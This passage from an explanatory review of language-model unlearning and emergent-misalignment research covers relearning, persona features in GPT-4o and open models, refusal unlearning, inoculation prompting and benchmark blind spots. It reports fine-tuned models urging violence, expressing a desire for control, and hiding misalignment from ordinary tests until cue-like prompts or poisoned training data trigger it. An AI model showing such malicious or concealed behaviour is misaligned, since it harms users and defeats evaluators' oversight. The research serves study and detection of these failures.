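Later training can also remove knowledge, so this view does not hold in every case. Gradient ascent at the highest learning rate destroyed Yi's knowledge along with everything else, and two of Deeb and Roger's methods seem to have removed the invented birth years. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an attempt to restore forgotten knowledge by removing a single direction from a model's activations. This raised accuracy for some unlearning methods but produced no confirmed recovery for two others, GradDiff and NPO-ILU. Those two may remove more knowledge, or the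 knowledge may remain somewhere this probe cannot reach.

A score can also rise after relearning because the model's general ability has partly recovered. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, unlearning had badly damaged the model, and relearning repaired some of that damage without bringing back the targeted knowledge. A relearning test therefore needs to measure subjects the model was meant to retain as well as the target. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppression from genuine forgetting.

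Developers want a permanent loss confined to the target, and Xu and colleagues found only one candidate. They combined gradient ascent and ordinary retain-set training with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Across 50 requests, Yi's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered only to 53.5%, a lasting loss of 12 points outside the target.

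The relearning in that experiment was gentler than in the others because it used none of the forget texts. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They therefore call the loss only "seemingly irreversible".

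## The view that narrow training changes the model's character

Another view concerns a model's dispositions after targeted training, whereas the views discussed so far mostly concern its capabilities. Supporters of this view argue that narrow training can leave a model's knowledge and fluency nearly intact but change how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. The model still gives clear, relevant answers, but they reflect a different and often worse character.

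The argument starts with pretraining, where the text comes from many kinds of author. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about money too, so a model predicts text better if it represents an author's traits in a way that applies across subjects. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on bad answers in one field, training could make those answers more probable by teaching each error separately, or by strengthening the representation of a careless or malicious author, which would affect answers in every field. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calls the second explanation the inference account, because the examples act as evidence about who wrote them.

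Such evidence can add up quickly. Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to write code with a hidden flaw. After one flawed program the odds are 20 to 99. After two they are 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. But if the customer had asked for flawed code, an honest programmer would have supplied it too, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99. On the inference account, the effects of training should follow the same pattern, though training doesn't literally perform this calculation.

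The rival explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, much as unlearning one subject harms others that share its weights. This explanation does not assume that the model represents an author behind the text.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

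The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to get money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Nadaf reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved, because nobody had picked those questions for their results.

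In a control experiment, the users asked for nearly identical vulnerable code to use in a security course. Fine-tuning on these examples produced far less of the broad misalignment, so the flaws in the code alone couldn't explain it. The main difference was what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which the inference account predicts should matter.

### Why the researchers discard incoherent answers

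In these experiments, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The coherence requirement matters because a judge may give garbled text a low alignment score even though the text expresses no intention. If incoherent answers were counted, a model badly damaged by gradient ascent could look malicious. Because they are filtered out, a high rate means that the model gives harmful answers a reader can follow.

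The filter removes incoherent answers from the count, but they are still part of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 are coherent but harmful. Its misalignment rate is 12% of all answers, or 20% of the coherent ones, and researchers use both conventions. Neither figure shows that 40% of the answers are incoherent, so a study also needs to report that rate.

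Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice and, as a control, on good advice in the same field. The table shows the results for medical advice, as percentages of 240 answers to the eight selected questions.

| Model | Misaligned after good advice | Misaligned after bad advice | Incoherent after good advice | Incoherent after bad advice |
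|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 22.9 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 35.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Most of the harmful behaviour was fluent, which supports the view that the models' character changed. But bad advice also made every model less coherent than good advice did. With bad security advice, the three smaller models each gave incoherent answers 15% to 18% of the time, so they were somewhat damaged as well as changed.

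Damage doesn't seem to be necessary for misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

A model can also keep its knowledge when its character changes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on advice written in an openly evil voice. The models became strongly misaligned, but their MMLU scores barely changed. Fine-tuning on merely incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment by the strict definition they used. Misalignment from evil advice is less surprising than misalignment from insecure code, because the training examples display the character openly, but the experiment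 still shows that character and knowledge can change separately.

### Persona features inside the model

If narrow training strengthens a character the model could already represent, researchers should be able to find that character in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" showed that training data other than insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, but not after fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions. When asked for quick ways to earn money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned, so emergent misalignment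 isn't simply the loss of that training.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that helped label medical tokens in the filtering experiments, to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They strengthened each of these features in the original GPT-4o and looked for misaligned answers, a technique called steering. Steering replaces the activations h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They limited α so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
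3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to check that this made them behave better.

Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. They call the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Many of the other features respond to sarcasm or fiction. Among the models they examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

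They propose that strengthening such a feature makes the narrow bad answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. But pretraining has already linked the feature to many other kinds of behaviour, so those become more probable too. Reinforcement learning experiments give this some support. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, a method that scores a model's own answers without showing it how a villain would speak. The models still became broadly misaligned, and some mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. This is easier to explain if the models already had the persona before this training.

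The changed models varied in character. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. The features that became active also differed.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open-weight models. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features they had selected as likely causes could induce misalignment. In the three models where they made the comparison, the average selected feature produced misalignment rates of 2% to 5%, compared with at most 0.2% for features chosen at random. The choice of feature clearly matters, but a plausible label is a poor predictor of whether steering a feature will cause misalignment.

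They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the effective features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. One possible reason is that a harmful answer in the assistant's role is much stronger evidence about the assistant's own character than a story about a villain is. The phrasing of machine-written text may also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

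### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

A feature found by comparing a model before and after bad training could be a symptom of misalignment rather than its cause. Nadaf therefore extracted a persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training.

Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral prompt, then process that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced many such differences to four main directions for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), and each subject's directions define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared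 with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represented recklessness similarly across the four subjects.

Removing a subspace from the activations means subtracting whatever part of them lies along its directions:

h_new = h − UUᵀh

Here the columns of U are the subspace's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If there is one direction and the activations extend 3 units along it, the operation subtracts those 3 units and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Nadaf applied this operation each time the model processed text during fine-tuning on bad advice. The weight experiments used a different fine-tuning setup, so they have a separate baseline.

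| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning in the weight experiments | 26.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed from the gradient | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona subspace added to activations | up to 45.4% |

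The last row is the best evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment, because that model had never trained on bad advice. As the strength of the addition increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random direction had no effect. When Nadaf increased the strength further, coherent answers became much rarer, so too large an addition along the same directions damages the model.

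Removing the subspace from the gradient had almost no effect. The removal stops the trained weights from changing along the persona's directions, but changes in other directions were enough to produce the behaviour. The subspace therefore shows where the character appears when the model runs, but not which weight changes cause it. This helps explain why Nadaf's attempts to edit the character out of the weights after training also failed.

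The 0.0% result is less impressive than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the operation may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, and did not test that model's general capabilities. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so a trained character must also affect behaviour in ways that don't depend on that subspace. All the measurements come from one instruction-trained model, so they can't establish that the persona came from pretraining.

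The control that first suggested the inference account also has a problem. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen on the original code datasets, insecure code led to misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the supposedly harmless security-course version led to 4.5% to 8.0%. Insecure code did have the stronger effect on a more sensitive measure, the change in the probability of misaligned answers after the first training step. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared, and ordinary friendly chat also moved the model in the misaligned direction. Much of the initial change is therefore unrelated to apparent intent, as the accumulation account would predict.

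### Unlearning refusals

The experiments described so far added bad examples to a model's training. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a behavior can have a similar effect. They wanted models that would stop refusing requests in one area, as a medical chatbot might need to, but still refuse them in others.

The researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen, prompts from one area and collected the refusals. They then used those refusals as the forget set for NPO, the unlearning method that lowers the probability of chosen answers. The models never trained on a harmful answer. The researchers ran the experiment once for cybersecurity and once for a broader category they call safety, with 637 prompts. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused before and after unlearning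 safety refusals, followed by its MMLU accuracy.

| Test | Mistral, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 → 36.6 | 98.0 → 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 → 10.0 | 93.0 → 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 → 39.5 | 100 → 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 → 96.5 | 100 → 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 → 16.7 | 41.7 → 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 → 9.5 | 32.0 → 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 → 16.7 | 35.0 → 7.0 |
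| Harmless requests | 42.0 → 34.5 | 51.5 → 10.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 → 58.0 | 71.7 → 71.5 |

In both models, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell by about as much as refusals in the target category. General knowledge hardly changed, though this is partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the models whose scores on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals, a narrower target, did less harm. Mistral's refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, and Qwen's from 98% to 91%. Refusals in the other categories changed by about ten points or less.

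The change spread roughly in line with how much the subjects overlapped inside the model. Mushtaq and colleagues compared activations in an early layer of Mistral before unlearning. The direction for safety was similar to the activations for all the other categories, while the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations for safety. Damage from unlearning facts spreads in a similar pattern, but here the change is in a disposition.

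Training on examples of refusals from the other categories at the same time prevented some of the harm. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity recovered to 69.5%, slightly above where it started, but its rate on bias reached only 56.5%. Qwen's rate recovered to 55% on cybersecurity and 70% on bias.

Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but a model that refuses less often may simply be doing what users ask, without malice. The model trained on insecure code, by contrast, proposed violence when someone asked about money. Domingues and colleagues treat a weakened tendency to refuse as a related but distinct failure. The figures for harmless requests support that distinction. Qwen also became much less likely to refuse those, so its general habit of refusing had weakened, which can happen without a villainous persona. The experiment is good evidence that removing a narrow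 disposition can change a broad one. Removing knowledge, such as facts about viruses, may not have the same effect, because lacking a fact implies much less about a model's character.

### What a single misalignment rate leaves out

Critics point out that the rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. The gap between 20% and 6% in the original experiment came entirely from the choice of questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the type of task matters more than the subject. Models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved most on tutoring prompts, even in new subjects, and much less on other tasks.

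A more serious objection is that a model may score as misaligned because it has become less capable. A false statement could reflect deception or lost knowledge. Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to distinguish between these possibilities. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. It also measures capability, coherence and refusals separately. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

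They express each change as a share of the room that the behaviour had to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 40% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% after, Δ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result.

Across eight open-weight models, the average Δ ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to size. The control models scored close to zero, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the misalignment. Capability loss explains at most part of it. The worst-affected model, Ministral 3 14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect this loss. But Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest score, 0.306, and lost only 1.7 points.

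The share of coherent answers also fell compared with the original models, by 23 points for Ministral, 11 for Llama and 26.5 for Qwen3 8B, whose Δ was a moderate 0.236. Coherence and misalignment did not rise and fall together, which suggests that they are separate side effects. But the benchmark scores only coherent answers, so a large drop leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample.

A single rate also doesn't show what kind of character a model has acquired. Answers to the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions on average, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned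 each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

### Inoculation prompting

If bad examples change a model's character because of what they imply about their author, then giving another explanation for the examples should reduce the change. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this by including an instruction in the training data that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the answers unchanged and remove the instruction after training.

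The simplest example uses mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. When they include an instruction about capitals instead, it learns to answer in Spanish but rarely uses capitals.

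In experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code or on examples of cheating on tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The method also worked on a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Those answers are harmless, but training on them without the added prompt had caused some misalignment.

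Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This is plausible because, at each token, training pushes up the model's score for the token in the training data in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2. For the instruction to work, its wording must therefore make the trait more likely. An instruction that described subtly faulty code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the faults did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites work by Wichers and colleagues in which prompts that elicited the trait more strongly also worked better. The paper's own prompts often failed to elicit bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused.

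A simple accumulation account does not easily explain why inoculation works, since the models trained on the same bad answers and still learned the narrow task. What they learned spread less beyond that task when the prompt already accounted for the behaviour. The security-course control may have worked the same way, by giving an innocent reason for the flawed code.

But the bad character may remain after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the original researchers, found that inoculated models became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the instruction used in training. Even harmless prompts of a similar form could trigger the misalignment, including some with the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course data also showed significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from that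 data. Inoculation left less of this hidden misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but some remained.

Other repairs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o behave well again with only 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then passed the usual tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. As with suppressed knowledge, the later training mostly affected when the behaviour appeared.

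Mixing good and bad examples from the start can hide a character just as well. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it scored the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

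## Does a good benchmark score show that a model is undamaged?

The GPT-4o model trained on poisoned fish recipes passed the ordinary tests. Many claims that targeted training left a model unharmed could rest on tests that miss harm in a similar way. Supporters of filtering point out that MMLU scores barely moved, but so do defenders of RMU, which scrambles activations on purpose. Anyone who takes a steady average as proof that a model is undamaged has to accept that both kinds of model are fine. Neither result is strong evidence if training can cause harm that the usual tests don't measure.

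A benchmark can miss damage because it has too few questions to distinguish a real loss from chance, or because few of its questions test what changed in the model.

### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

HumanEval is a test of 164 short programming problems. Tang and Khanna used it to compare two unlearned models, one trained with SimNPO alone and one with their CLReg term added. The first solved 74 problems (45.1%) and the second solved 68 (41.5%). CLReg may have reduced the model's programming ability, or the difference may be due to chance.

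To find out, treat the problems as a random sample of all problems of this kind. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score would vary from one sample of problems to another. It is 3.9 points for the first model and 3.8 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.5 points. The observed gap of 3.7 points is therefore 0.67 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

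Researchers usually call a gap significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone produces one time in 20. Here that means 10.7 points, or 18 problems. The test would miss a true loss of that size about half the time. It would miss a true loss of 15 points (about 2.8 standard errors) one time in five, even though that is a third of the model's programming score. Detecting a loss of 3.7 points four times out of five would take about 2,900 problems.

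This calculation ignores that both models attempted the same problems. Suppose the second model solved 68 of the 74 problems the first solved, and no others. All six changes would then be losses, and if gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be about 3%. If the second model instead lost 16 problems and gained 10, the same gap of six could easily be due to chance. Studies can distinguish these cases without further testing by reporting gains and losses separately.

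Tang and Khanna found no difference larger than 1.2 standard errors, among those for which they could calculate a standard error, and concluded that general capability was "preserved". But the 95% range for the change on HumanEval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7, so this result doesn't rule out a loss. To rule one out, researchers have to name the largest loss they would accept and show that the range excludes anything larger, as Maiwald and colleagues did for non-viral proteins.

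A bigger benchmark helps detect only losses that are spread across many subjects. In the same comparison, the standard error of the difference on MMLU was about 0.6 points, so MMLU would usually detect a general decline of 1.6 points. It could easily miss a loss confined to biology, which is why O'Brien and colleagues scored that subject separately. But a separate score is based on fewer questions, so its standard error is larger.

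Some scores improve as a model's answers get worse. When Tang and Khanna applied CLReg at full strength, their combined score for forgetting and general performance rose from 0.69 to 0.79, but the answers to forget-set questions became so repetitive that a single four-word sequence made up 47% of all four-word sequences, compared with 6% before. The forgetting part of the score goes up when a model doesn't reproduce the old answer, even if it produces gibberish instead.

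### Harmless questions that an unlearned model can't answer

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues looked for damage that standard benchmarks miss. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the answer.

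They looked for such questions in two ways. For questions close to the target, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forget text explained how to make a bomb by mixing two substances, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. This process did not use the unlearned model, so the questions were not chosen for making it fail.

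To search more widely, Ko and colleagues trained a second model, Llama 2 7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. After each question, a judge model read the unlearned model's answer and set the main part of the reward:

- An invalid question earned 0.
- A valid question that produced gibberish earned 10.
- Any other valid question earned between 0 and 9, with more for a worse answer.

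The question-writer also earned bonuses for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning, since it could otherwise keep repeating one successful question. A penalty limited how far its writing drifted from its original style. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that earned 10, then removed invalid questions, questions that overlapped with the forget set, and many near-duplicates. This left 75 to 350 questions for each unlearned model.

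They tested four unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter chat models. RMU used a forget set drawn from biology papers, and the other methods used 50 harmful examples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. The first two columns of results show how often the judge gave an answer the lowest score, 1 out of 10. MT-Bench uses a similar judge to score open-ended answers.

| Method | Worst score, questions near the target | Worst score, questions found by the search | MMLU, before → after | ARC-easy, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
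|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed outputs on retained text | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 7.3 → 7.0 |

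The original models never got the lowest score on the questions near the target, and got it on at most 1% of the questions found by the search. RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage. It hardly changed the benchmark scores, but almost half of the questions near the target produced a useless answer. The benchmarks did show some of the damage from the two gradient ascent methods, which lowered ARC-easy scores by 7 to 11 points. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

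Scores on TruthfulQA rose for all the methods except RMU, where they stayed the same. Ko and colleagues point out that the other three methods had used TruthfulQA as their retain set, which likely explains the gains. Because those models were trained on the benchmark, their scores on it aren't an independent check for damage.

Judged against the reference model, most of these failures count as damage. Leaving 50 harmful examples out of training would hardly stop a model from answering questions about cooking. RMU is a less clear case. One of its failures was on a question about how virology relates to other sciences. A model that had never read the biology papers might answer that question less well, but it would still write in sentences.

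### What a search for failures says about ordinary use

The 98.7% figure comes from harmless questions that Ko and colleagues kept because the RMU model had failed them, so a high failure rate was nearly guaranteed. It does not mean that the model fails almost every harmless question. The search proves that there are many harmless questions the model fails, but not how often a user would ask one.

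A model can lose little accuracy on a benchmark and still fail on many questions. Suppose that one ordinary question in 1,000 falls into a knowledge hole. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would contain one such question on average, which would lower accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. But a search could find hundreds of them, and a service that answers a million questions a day would give about 1,000 useless answers daily.

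Searching only for questions on which the unlearned model does worse also favours the original model. Any two models differ somewhere, so a determined search could probably find questions that the original fails and the unlearned model answers. Searching equally hard in both directions would show how much more often the unlearned model does worse than the original. On the questions found for the three methods other than RMU, the original models averaged only about 6 out of 10, so some of those questions were fairly hard even before unlearning.

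The questions near the target are better evidence because nobody selected them for failure. But they cover only material close to the forget set, and there were just 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods. For RMU, the standard error of the failure rate is about five points, so chance can't explain a rise from zero to 46%.

A later study, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested models that process images as well as text on a fixed set of harmless requests. The requests called for patterns found in the harmful answers in the forget set, such as a step-by-step layout or the phrase "fill A with B", and each was checked by hand. After RMU, the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to these requests fell by more than 79%, while its scores on three standard image benchmarks declined only modestly.

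These requests resemble the forget set in form but not subject. The result suggests that unlearning can damage a model's patterns for organising an answer as well as its knowledge of facts. Few benchmarks group their questions by form, so their scores may not reveal this damage. You and colleagues developed a method that protects these patterns during unlearning. It restored over 98% of the original response quality, so at least some of the damage is avoidable.

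Failures like these are hard to fix after unlearning. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the failed questions, none of the questions near the target still got the lowest score, but some answers to the forget-set prompts became harmful again: 10% after ordinary training and 90% after training to match the original model's outputs. They also tried adding failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the failure rate near the target went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and each new search still found many failures. Passing a test built from one model's known failures is therefore weak evidence that the next version is undamaged.

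### A blind comparison of ordinary answers

Knowledge-hole probing looks for bad answers, so it would miss a model that writes good sentences but has a different outlook or chooses odd subjects. Persona benchmarks test for some of this by measuring the probability that a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it agrees with a statement. But two models can both answer "yes" and give very different explanations.

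Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared whole answers instead. Their audit has five steps:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups on related subjects, and have the original and altered models answer the same prompts.
2. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each model and describes in words how they differ.
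3. A second language model, the judge, reads that description together with an answer to a prompt that the first one never saw. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the original model's answers tend to get higher scores than the altered model's.
5. A correction allows for the number of descriptions tested.

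The blind test in the third step matters because a language model asked to describe a difference between two sets of answers will usually produce one, even if both sets came from the same model. A made-up difference shouldn't help the judge tell new answers apart.

The audit uses a number called AUC to measure how well a description separates the two models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the altered one, counting ties as half. Suppose the judge gives three of the original's answers 80, 60 and 40, and three of the altered model's answers 70, 30 and 20. The original's answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the models perfectly.

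The correction is necessary because of the number of tests. If 135 descriptions were all worthless and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a separation at least that strong if the description were worthless. It looks for the last result in the ranking whose p-value is at most

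0.05 × (its rank ÷ 135)

and confirms that result and all those above it. The limit is about 0.0004 for the first result and 0.015 for the 41st. On average, no more than 5% of the confirmed descriptions should be false, which would be about two in 41.

To check that the audit could find a known change, they instructed a Gemini model to answer as if it had one of 36 traits, such as a belief in Hinduism or a desire for power. In every run, the audit confirmed at least one description that named the trait, even though it used only prompts about other traits. Such instructions change a model's answers strongly, so their effects are easier to find than the side effects of a small weight change.

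### Ten edits and a forgotten wizard

Pope and colleagues then audited a Llama 3 model after ten edits with ROME, the fact-editing method, and a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: statements expressing 135 dispositions, openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of confirmed descriptions over three runs.

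| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Confirmed after ROME edits | Confirmed after forgetting Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona statements | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| BOLD sentence openings | 50 | 37 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 15 | 13 | 0.7 |

On the yes/no version of the persona test, the ROME edits changed the probability of agreement by only about 0.015 on average. But when the edited model wrote full answers, it often turned a statement about feelings into a questionnaire with rating scales. It also digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When given sentence openings about entertainers, it described many of the entertainers as political figures. The judge could distinguish the two models on this group with an AUC of 0.88.

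One edit changed a theatre director's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another changed someone's place of death to Tajikistan. Pope and colleagues suspect that the new associations spilled over into other subjects, and that the questionnaires came from the question format of the editing prompts. ROME's usual checks gave a partial warning, since the score for leaving similar facts alone was 0.80 out of 1, but a developer could not have predicted from that score that Soviet politics would appear in a film star's biography.

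The audit also found that the edited model more often defended deception and the pursuit of dominance, but the evidence for this is weaker. The AUC for the relevant examples was about 0.58 to 0.61. Each description also contains several claims, so it can pass because one claim helps the judge even if another is wrong. Pope and colleagues used a language model to summarise the confirmed descriptions into themes, but did not test the themes separately.

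The Harry Potter model did much better. No description passed on the persona prompts, and the average AUC across all 135 was 0.50. The average is stronger evidence than the lack of passing descriptions, because many small differences could each fail the test but would still push the average above chance. On the sentence openings, however, the original model tended to supply names and dates, while the unlearned one more often left blanks or wrote something vague or false. None of the confirmed descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. A model that had never read the books should still be able to complete a sentence about an actor, so this looks like collateral damage, though mild. The highest AUC was 0.644, so the judge would rank a pair of answers correctly about 64% of the time.

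How many descriptions pass depends on the judge. With two other judge models, the average number confirmed per prompt collection fell from 29 to 14 and 17 for ROME, and from 3.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 for Harry Potter. In one run on the persona prompts with a Gemini judge, only 9 of 135 descriptions passed for ROME. The main judge was generally better at telling the models apart, so the others may have missed some real differences. With all three judges, the edits appeared to change more than the unlearning did, but the finding about Harry Potter depends largely on a single judge.

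The audit samples typical answers and could easily miss the rare failures that Ko and colleagues looked for. It also detects only differences, so a reader still has to decide whether a change is for the worse and whether a reference model would show the same change.

### Traces in the activations

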